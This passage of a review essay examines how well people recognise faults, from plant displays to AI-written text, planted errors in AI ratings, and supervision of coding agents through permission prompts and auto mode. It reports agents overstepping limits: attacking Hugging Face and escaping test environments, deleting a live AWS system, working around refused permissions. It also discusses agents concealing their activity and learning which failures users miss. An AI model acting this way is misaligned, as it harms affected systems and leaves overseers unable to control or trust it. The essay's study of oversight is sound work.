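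The ecological display gave a clear advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios with unfamiliar faults. Elsewhere the three displays produced similar scores. A test of this pattern that adjusted for how demanding the operators found each period gave a p-value of 0.02, and the pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological display to help with unfamiliar faults after the alarm too, but it did not. They suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out actions, for which all three displays used the same controls.

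In this situation an operator has neither an alarm nor a procedure to rely on, so the result is important if it holds. But it rests on only six scores, one per crew, for each combination of display, scenario type and phase. The observer watched the operators live and could presumably see which display they were using. Operators also earned points for doing what the experts had listed, and Lau and colleagues did not report separately how often an operator suspected a fault that wasn't there. A display that shows every small imbalance could easily lead to more of these false suspicions in a working plant, which has small imbalances all day, unlike a ten-minute scenario.

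## Can experienced people recognise faulty AI outputs?

An ecological display can reveal an unforeseen fault because the readings of a working plant have to balance, and a fault can upset that balance. The wording of an AI system's answer has no comparable connection to whether the answer is true. A language model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, and both can be fluent and specific.

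People can learn to recognise faulty AI outputs only if the faults come with visible cues that stay the same long enough to learn. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an intuition, valid cues and practice with feedback, may both be unmet here. A false answer may look exactly like a correct one until someone checks it against the facts. By the time users have learned to recognise a model's errors, its developer may also have replaced it with one that makes different errors.

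### Getting to know an opaque system

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more hopeful. They discuss systems whose users can't see how inputs lead to outputs, using mostly military examples. Users can still watch how such a system performs, and Wood and Rebera argue that people are good at noticing what matters in a situation, even when they can't put it into rules.

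A skilled operator has been compared with an animal handler, who learns from small signs what the animal is about to do and why. On this view, part of an operator's training is getting to know the system, including the signs that it is near the limit of what it can do.

Wood and Rebera offer the comparison with animal handling as an argument and have no data on it. They are right that people can learn to recognise when something is going wrong without understanding its inner workings, as the neonatal nurses did with sepsis. But the comparison assumes that a system's behaviour changes noticeably when it is in difficulty. An animal that is tired or frightened moves differently, whereas a language model may write about a subject it handles badly in the same assured style as any other. A handler may also work with one animal for years, while Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain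 a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. They add that few users will know much about the technology, that automation bias can distort their judgement, and that the default should be not to use an opaque system unless it clearly helps.

In one example, a threat-detection system flags an unarmed person, and a guard reviewing the video sees that the person has no weapon. The guard catches the error by judging the same scene independently, without any feel for the system. This works only when the reviewer can see what the AI system was judging and knows enough to judge it.

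### Recognising AI-written text

The best evidence that people can learn an AI system's habits comes from a different task, identifying who wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half were by people, and the rest were AI articles with the same titles and similar lengths.

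Four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. This gives a d' (sensitivity) of about 0.1, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five others who often used the models to write or edit flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d' of about 3.3. Across five experiments, the majority verdict of these five was wrong for only one article in 300.

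Five people is a small group, but chance is unlikely to explain their results. The researchers first tested one daily user, who did almost perfectly, and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. None received training or feedback during the study. They noticed words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as lists of three and quotations that all sounded alike.

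The results also show that this skill can weaken when a new model writes differently. One of the five relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, a rival to ChatGPT that overuses different words. On articles by Claude, this reader's hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 30%. Another reader, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each earlier experiment but caught only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model that wrote more informally. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs that the five had listed, the same reader caught none. The group's verdict stayed accurate because its members relied on different cues.

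Readers who were not selected for how much they use AI do much worse. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that 1,054 participants could not tell news written by any of six AI models from news written by humans. Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance when judging whether a human or an AI had written abstracts in their own field.

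Nobody appears to have repeated the test on frequent users with 2026 models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers in an online survey, and an automated check also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. The researchers think the raters did well largely because respondents had not tried to hide that they used AI, and expect the method to become less reliable.

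AI prose still contains cues to its origin, at least for other AI systems. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the company whose model wrote a text. The best models were right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. These figures don't show how many of the cues a person could recognise.

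### Why recognising authorship is different from spotting an error

Whether a person or an AI wrote a text does not determine whether it is correct. Russell and her colleagues did not examine the articles' accuracy, because their readers seldom seemed to use it as a cue. The readers had learned to recognise the models' writing style, which is the same in true and false sentences.

A person who supervises an AI system usually knows that the system wrote the output, so signs of AI authorship don't help them find the faulty ones, because good outputs show the same signs. These signs are more useful when authorship is in doubt. For example, an editor who suspects that a language model wrote a submission has a reason to check its references. Training people to spot AI-made faces is limited in the same way, because it teaches them to tell where a picture came from, not whether a statement is true.

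Recognising a model's style is also easier to learn than recognising its errors. Someone who asks a model for a paragraph knows that the model wrote it, so every use provides a correctly labelled example of its style. Errors aren't labelled, so if a user accepts a false answer and nothing goes wrong, the answer will seem correct. Heavy use can therefore make someone excellent at recognising a model's style while teaching them little about its mistakes, and can even make them trust it too much.

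### Planted errors in AI ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores so that they could measure how well people spotted them. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The researchers moved 34 of its 120 scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first rated 12 videos on ten criteria without the AI. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores because it could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

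Dong and colleagues later dropped eight of the altered scores as unsuitable and compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of a reference score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the raters caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. That gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the raters did much better than guessing but were reluctant to flag.

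The raters caught larger errors more often. They flagged 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error moves the AI score from one end of the scale to the other, yet the raters missed it in nearly half of their judgements.

At these rates, if 1% of the AI's scores were wrong, only about 4% of the raters' flags would be right. The study is also very small. It had 26 errors across three sizes, or fewer than nine of each size on average, so a few unusually obvious errors could have produced much of the trend.

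Several features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. The researchers left out errors that needed knowledge from outside the video and cases where the experts had no clear consensus. The raters had also scored every point before they saw the AI's version, so they could compare it with their own answer. In ordinary use, people often see the AI's answer first and have no earlier judgement to compare it with. But the raters often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's scores, which suggests that some of these points were inherently hard to score.

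A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which is a weak way to establish the truth. This weakness matters less for detection, because the overall result barely changed when Dong and colleagues set the reference scores in four other ways.

The raters seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% of those beside planted errors and 17% of those beside sound AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But a rater who has already given a good score has no reason to change it after seeing a bad one from the AI. Of the changes beside planted errors, 17% moved towards the false score, or roughly 11 of the 312 judgements. The raters' failure to flag 56% of the errors is therefore more worrying than their revisions.

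### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center evaluated a language model's answers about papers they knew well because they had written them. Each scientist chose three papers and asked 12 questions about them. The model, which was small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, answered from passages of the papers. Each scientist spent two hours commenting on the answers, first freely and then with an inventory of questions about particular kinds of error. The researchers had developed the inventory by analysing 68 earlier answers with other scientists.

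Without the inventory, the scientists were good at noticing scientific errors. All ten found answers containing misinterpretations of a paper, and eight found answers with wrong details. One scientist had asked what a diffractive optic is. The model's answer described it as changing light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. This sounds expert because it uses terms from optics, but it leaves out diffraction, the principle the device works by. The scientist noticed the omission at once because the device is named after diffraction.

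Invented material was much harder to notice. Only one to three of the ten scientists mentioned each type, such as made-up numbers, equations or references, without prompting. Only one noticed a false citation, because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the inventory, several more found false citations. The paper's table lists eight who did, although its text names only five.

These people had written the papers, so ignorance of the subject can't explain why they missed the citation errors. They were probably reading for the science, and a wrong page number or journal title doesn't make a scientific claim look odd. The inventory included an explicit question about citations, which prompted them to look. This prompting is closer to a systematic check than to an improvement in recognition.

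Like the teaching-video study, this one is too small for firm conclusions. No comparison group reread the answers without the inventory, so the scientists may have found some of the extra errors just by reading the answers again. Nobody established how many errors the answers contained or how often the scientists objected to something correct, so the study gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The model was also weak by 2026 standards. A stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

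### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

A person might catch an AI error because they know the subject or because they know which errors that kind of system tends to make. The three main studies differ in which kind of knowledge they test.

| Study | What people judged | Knowledge of the subject | Familiarity with AI | False alarms counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Who wrote an article | Not required | Compared frequent users with others | Yes |
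| Dong and colleagues | AI scores for teaching videos | Teaching experience, but uneven knowledge of the topics | Not tested | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | AI answers about their own papers | Very high | Varied, but not compared | No |

None of these studies shows whether experience with a system's errors makes people better at catching new ones. To test this, researchers could recruit specialists in one subject, show half of them a few hundred of a model's answers with the errors marked, and then test all of them on new answers from that model and its successor.

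When Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed their list of errors, two scientists and a model developer described what was wrong with the same answers. Of their 49 labels, 20 were shared by both sides, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For an answer about testing a set of microphones, the developer noted a lack of detail, while the scientist who knew the work saw that the answer had skipped the main test and so got the sequence wrong. Three people are too few to show how often this happens, but it is plausible that scientific knowledge and knowledge of model development help people notice different errors.

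In the EduPanel study, the raters' knowledge of teaching did not make up for their lack of knowledge of biology. The narrator of one video placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. Although this error was in a video, the raters would presumably miss it in an AI's answer too.

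The same study suggests that an AI system's errors can follow a pattern worth learning. When EduPanel ran on Google's Gemini, its scores were too generous by an average of 0.67 on points that depended on what the video showed, compared with 0.24 on points that a transcript could settle. A rater who knew this could discount the scores on visual points. But when Dong and colleagues ran the same process with a GPT model, which saw only sampled frames, the average excess on visual points fell to 0.06. A rater trained on the Gemini version would then have been correcting for a bias that had mostly gone. Both versions were too generous about factual accuracy, by 0.83 and 0.66, so a rater could have discounted those scores in either version.

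People may also learn to rely on a cue that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the model's answer came with a source that supported it, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to accept correct advice (77%, compared with 34% otherwise), but those who had been right were less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, compared with 92% otherwise). The answers with supporting sources may have differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that a supporting source made physicians more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice, without helping them tell the two apart.

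### What prompts people to check

Outside experiments, people may still find an error that nobody recognised if someone checks the output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, matched to the population on age, income and other characteristics. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Those who knew of the technology then answered an open question about whether, why and how they checked its results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

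A quarter of them said they compared the output with other sources, such as a search engine or a reputable website. Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. These people use recognition to decide when to check. Kelley and colleagues warn that they may therefore not check an output that contains only errors that are hard to spot.

These percentages describe what people chose to mention, so the real share who rely on suspicion could be much higher. People may also say they check more often than they do. One respondent checked only when unsure, and trusted their knowledge to catch errors on familiar subjects. That trust is reasonable, but even the NASA scientists missed false citations in answers about their own papers.

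Others stopped checking as they gained experience. One said they had come to trust the answers over time. A different respondent had never checked, because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." The person who came to trust the answers may have learned that the system was reliable for their purposes, or their trust may have grown partly because they didn't notice its errors. The survey didn't test whether anyone's AI results were correct, so we can't tell which happened.

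### Errors that a reader can see

Readers are most likely to recognise an error when it conflicts with something they know well. A specialist can plausibly notice a definition that gets a basic principle wrong, a score far from what the work deserves, or a description of an experiment that could not have happened that way. An attentive reader may also notice that two parts of an answer contradict each other, or that the model has answered a different question. One of the NASA scientists asked how diffractive optics are made and got a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses. Nothing in it looked false, but the scientist noticed that it did not answer the question.

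Experienced readers still need an outside check for plausible numbers and references. They also need one for claims outside their own field, even if the rest of the answer is familiar. Small errors in an AI's judgement are also hard to spot, because an expert may mistake them for a reasonable difference of opinion.

Omissions may be the hardest faults to recognise, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. When asked about the limits of a modelling method, the system in the NASA study discussed computing costs but left out the paper's main point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper's author could notice the omission because they expected to find that point in the answer. One scientist worried that a reader who didn't know the paper would have no way to tell that a whole section was missing. That reader would have to open the paper or ask someone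 who knew it to find out.

A check is useful only if its result could differ from the AI system's answer. Opening a cited article shows whether it exists and what it contains, but the model chose that article, and the physicians often accepted wrong advice that came with a supporting source. Searching for other evidence is a more independent check. Asking a second AI model may help, but the two models behind EduPanel both rated factual accuracy too highly, so their agreement on accuracy would have been weak evidence. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as Dong's raters did, although this takes much of the time the system was meant to save.

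Reviewers shouldn't rely on suspicion alone to decide what to check. An organisation can require someone to look up every reference and important number, and to check a random sample of the outputs that looked fine. If errors are rare, the sample will contain few of them, but it is the only part of this routine that can reveal what reviewers miss.

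## Can people supervising AI agents notice abnormal behaviour in time?

An AI agent may already have deleted files or sent a message by the time its supervisor sees anything odd, whereas a reviewer who finds a false reference in an AI system's answer can remove it before anyone relies on it. How quickly the supervisor has to notice depends on the action. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, so spotting a bad edit an hour later may be soon enough, but nobody can take back an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions of agents built on its Claude models are irreversible. Claude itself made the estimate from a sample of nearly a million actions, some of which probably took place in tests.

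### What a supervisor can see

Most of the evidence concerns software developers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. A developer supervising a coding agent can look at the agent's requests for permission, a log of its actions (often with its written reasoning), the finished work, and any alerts from software that checks the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67% checked its reasoning or logs, and 39% used another tool or agent to check its work.

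A permission request describes a single action, not where a series of actions is heading, and a full log can be too long to follow. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The agent wrote about 2,400 words each time before handing back to the user. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 63% of practitioners had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing.

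Nuclear plant operators also have more readings than they can follow, but they watch one plant for years and learn how its readings move together. A developer may run several agents at once, some of which start agents of their own. One of Salerno's interviewees said "you can't really perceive" what these sub-agents are doing. An agent can also reach the same result in many ways, so an unfamiliar command is weak evidence of trouble. Whatever the developer does learn about normal behaviour may go out of date when a new model replaces the old one.

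Claude Code's turns also vary in length. Half last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026, long enough for a supervisor to start doing something else.

Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents. Their framework adds slower layers of oversight. In one, developers look for patterns across many runs and can then retrain or redesign the system. They could notice a gradual change that no single run reveals, but often only after the first harm, so this layer is better at preventing further harm.

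### Do experienced users know when to step in?

In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

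Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. If that is right, users learn from practice to recognise trouble, much as the neonatal nurses did.

Users' reasons for interrupting give this reading limited support. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). A user who corrects the agent may have noticed a fault, but one who supplies missing context may only have remembered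 something they forgot to say. Anthropic did not break these reasons down by user experience, so interruptions unrelated to faults could account for much of the rise.

Longer turns could also produce more interruptions without any improvement in judgement. In Anthropic's later study, a typical instruction led to about 5 actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If those figures applied to the new and experienced users in the February data, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. This comparison is rough, because the later study rated people's expertise at the task in hand, not their time with the tool. After adjusting for the kind of work and other differences, it found only 9% more actions per instruction for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% more from bottom to top. If experienced users' turns were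 only 41% longer, they would still interrupt about 28% more often per action than new users.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. In addition, not everyone counted as a new user is also counted as an experienced one. The February data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication five months later had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or had little use for it, would probably have stopped well before then. Following the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, would deal with both problems.

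Claude Code's default settings also matter, because they required users to approve each action. A user who refuses a bad command at the approval prompt has noticed the problem just as much as one who stops the agent halfway through, but the refusal may not be counted as an interruption. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore reflect a change in when users step in rather than greater vigilance.

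Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions depends on how often the agent needs help as well as on how alert the user is. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Whether that is worrying depends on how many of those turns contained faults, which the usage data don't show.

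### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says such a high rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. Researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve after many similar requests.

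The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch dangerous requests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, approves 97% of requests. So does a user who refuses 30 at random, but that user catches less than one dangerous request on average. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% and so look more careless than either of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot faults, since a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

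Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring detection. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's software for checking an agent's actions without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed.

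There were too many testers for chance to explain such a low figure. The setting might explain it, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Anthropic used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the software refused, which matters because software that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

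If the testers refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d' (sensitivity) would be about 0.8 and their c (criterion) about 1.5. They would be better than chance at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but extremely reluctant to refuse any command. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people. Still, it suggests that people could catch many more dangerous commands by being more cautious, though they would also refuse many more harmless ones.

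Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this difference. However, people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, some of the difference could be because the testers who saw the command late were hastier to begin with.

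Many actions run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that automatically approve certain commands. If these rules remove mostly routine requests, a larger share of the remaining requests should be doubtful, which makes the 97% somewhat more worrying.

### Does the request fit the task?

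Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents volunteered for a survey about permissions, so they may be unusually interested in the subject, and people tend to overstate how carefully they work.

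The survey is more useful for showing what prompts people to look closely. About 64% said they paid more attention to an unexpected request, and 67% were less likely to grant one that did not fit the task. This is the kind of recognition Klein described. The developer knows roughly what the job should involve and notices when a request departs from it. One interviewee's agent asked to delete the whole C drive, and recognising that this was wrong required no knowledge of AI.

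An agent can also exceed its task without asking for anything. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. It had permission to do so, and the supervisor could find out only by checking projects that should have stayed the same. While debugging, the interviewee who described the C drive request refused several requests from the agent. It then stopped asking and carried on, and it was unclear whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had worked around the refusals.

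Time pressure can override all of this. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of what the agent produced. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers of these tools not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants, since the user may only have been tired or in a hurry. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached, which suggests that people can see a request without recognising what is wrong with it.

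### Who noticed the 2026 incidents, and when?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The two companies seem to have noticed different parts of the problem separately. Hugging Face recognised an attack but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible for the attack only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that this had already been done. This sequence doesn't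 show whether an engineer at OpenAI or an automated monitor first noticed the behaviour, so it can't be counted as a success for human recognition.

Detection took much longer when measured from the first signs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that agents were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, which OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better displays or training may help people who miss a sign, but those who notice one and carry on need a clear duty to investigate and the authority to stop the work.

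As with the lookouts' reports on the Royal Majesty, we can't judge how badly OpenAI's staff did without also knowing how many similar oddities turned out to be harmless. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out most of the earlier signs and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened.

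METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than one person could have followed. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need over 190 hours. A person could have recognised a suspicious message if they had seen it, but software would first have had to flag it.

In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. That was too late to prevent the access, but OpenAI could still investigate it and look for similar cases.

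### Proposed signs of abnormal behaviour

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 possible signs that an AI system is acting outside human control. It rates each one by how feasible it would be to monitor and how much it would reveal. The paper draws on published research and 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information). The table gives five of the signs, each with a possible innocent explanation.

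| Sign | Feasibility | Value | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing far more than the task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal | High | High | The agent is being thorough, or the instruction was vague |
| Giving plausible reasons that hide the true extent of its activity | Medium | High | A short summary leaves out routine steps |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying itself to other machines | Low without access to private data | High | A new software package needs to download files |
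| Unusual chains of decisions, such as acting independently | Medium | Medium | The agent has found a better route |
| Activity at a pace or for a length of time no human could manage | Medium | Low | All agents can work this way |

The ratings are based on expert judgement, and Bollinger and colleagues say they have not tested their framework against real incidents. They wrote mainly for outside analysts, who may not know whether a person or an AI system is behind some activity. A supervisor already knows an agent is at work, so they learn nothing from inhuman speed. But they also know what they asked the agent to do, so they can more easily judge whether its actions are excessive or disproportionate.

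In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine repair task and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger standard security alarms. An engineer who saw the plan would probably have recognised that it was out of proportion to the task, but only if the agent had stopped before carrying it out. Software can sometimes detect this kind of mismatch too. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the discrepancy.

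Extra work is probably an unreliable sign of abnormal behaviour in everyday use. One of Salerno's interviewees found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and rewrote a project's introductory document. If agents often do harmless extra work, a supervisor who treats all of it as suspicious will raise many false alarms. Extra work that reaches new systems, uses new privileges or can't be undone deserves more attention.

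The three experts who advised on the part of the study about behaviour all doubted that anyone could detect an AI system's intent. One said that people can observe behaviour but not goals. Another thought scientists had not yet established whether current AI systems have goals in the way humans do. The third stressed how hard it is to separate what a person directed from what the system did by itself. Supervisors can avoid much of this difficulty, because they can see that a task did not require opening a password file without knowing why the agent opened it.

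Automating the search for anomalies is also hard. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to flag odd server or browser behaviour had "never really succeeded", and that signatures people wrote for known threats had worked better. But a signature, like any alarm, detects only what someone has foreseen.

### Are people being pushed out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and add a problem that her operators did not have. An agent's users have to check its actions for safety while trying to get their own work done, and every careful check delays that work. Developers may then use these users' approvals as a measure of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training could produce more of both, which would make poor checking more likely still. An agent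 might even learn which failures its users tend to overlook.

This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct evidence that it has happened. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Some experienced Claude Code users may have adapted by watching for trouble instead of approving every step.

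The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the claim that a long series of permission prompts is a weak safeguard. It did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show that supervising agents damages people's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about much else, but both favour saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the argument does not depend on it.

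Suppose software filters 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If it passes 900 harmless ones automatically and sends the rest to a person, 10% of what that person sees will be dangerous instead of 1%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the person should do better, and will have far less to read. But nobody will see any dangerous requests the filter passes. If it missed 11%, as auto mode did in the experiment, it would pass about one of the 10, so the person would still need to check a sample of what it had allowed.

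### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, override them and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework partly in response to this requirement.

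The article covers uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so it would not normally apply to a developer's coding assistant. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

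Article 14 does not specify what share of anomalies overseers must catch or how quickly. A company could provide a readable log, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether its overseers would notice 10% or 90% of dangerous actions. To find out, it would have to test them on cases it already knew to be normal or abnormal.

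## Does structured case review improve recognition of abnormal states?

A company that found its overseers missed most dangerous actions would need a way to train them. They would learn slowly from experience alone, because serious faults are rare and feedback is poor. Structured case review is meant to provide the missing practice and feedback. A trainee works through a past or invented case in a set format, commits to a judgement, and then compares it with what happened or with how experts reasoned about the same case.

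### How review might help

Case review may help simply by adding cases to memory. If fire commanders recognise a fire by its likeness to hundreds of earlier ones, a trainee who studies 40 fires in a month may remember cases that would take years to encounter on the job. Review should then help most with faults that resemble the cases studied.

Review might also draw trainees' attention to cues they overlook. If the trainee nurse who turned up the incubator had written down her explanation and then read her instructor's, she would have learned which other signs mattered. A written case is worse at teaching what a cue looks like, because someone who reads that a baby's skin is mottled doesn't have to notice it.

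Some operators misunderstand how their system works, and more routine experience won't correct them. An officer who assumes that a GPS receiver goes blank when it loses the satellites will trust any position on its screen, and he won't discover his mistake in years of uneventful voyages. In 2009 Klein and Holly Baxter argued that expertise grows in steps because people keep a flawed mental model (their understanding of how something works) until a failure makes them replace it. Reading about somebody else's failure might have the same effect with less harm. An operator with a better model should notice other faults that work the same way as the one in the case, even if they look different.

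People who have spent a morning reading about disasters may become more suspicious without getting better at recognising abnormal states. Researchers can rule this out only by counting false alarms.

### Getting cues out of experts

A trainer has to know what experts noticed to write a useful case, but experts often can't say when asked directly. The critical decision method, an interview technique that Klein's group developed from the fireground study, avoids this problem by having interviewers ask about one real incident at a time.

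The interviewer chooses an incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Incidents in which the expert made a mistake are also useful. Routine incidents reveal little, because most trained people can handle them. As in the fireground study, the expert then tells the story, and the two of them build a timeline and go through the events again, often with a sketch map. On this second pass, the interviewer identifies each moment when the expert's understanding changed, and asks which cues mattered, what the expert expected next, and whether the goal changed. This produces a list of critical cues and a record of how the expert's understanding developed.

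Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember such incidents well even after a year or more, partly because they had thought and talked about them since. Retelling the incidents may also have made their accounts neater than the events were.

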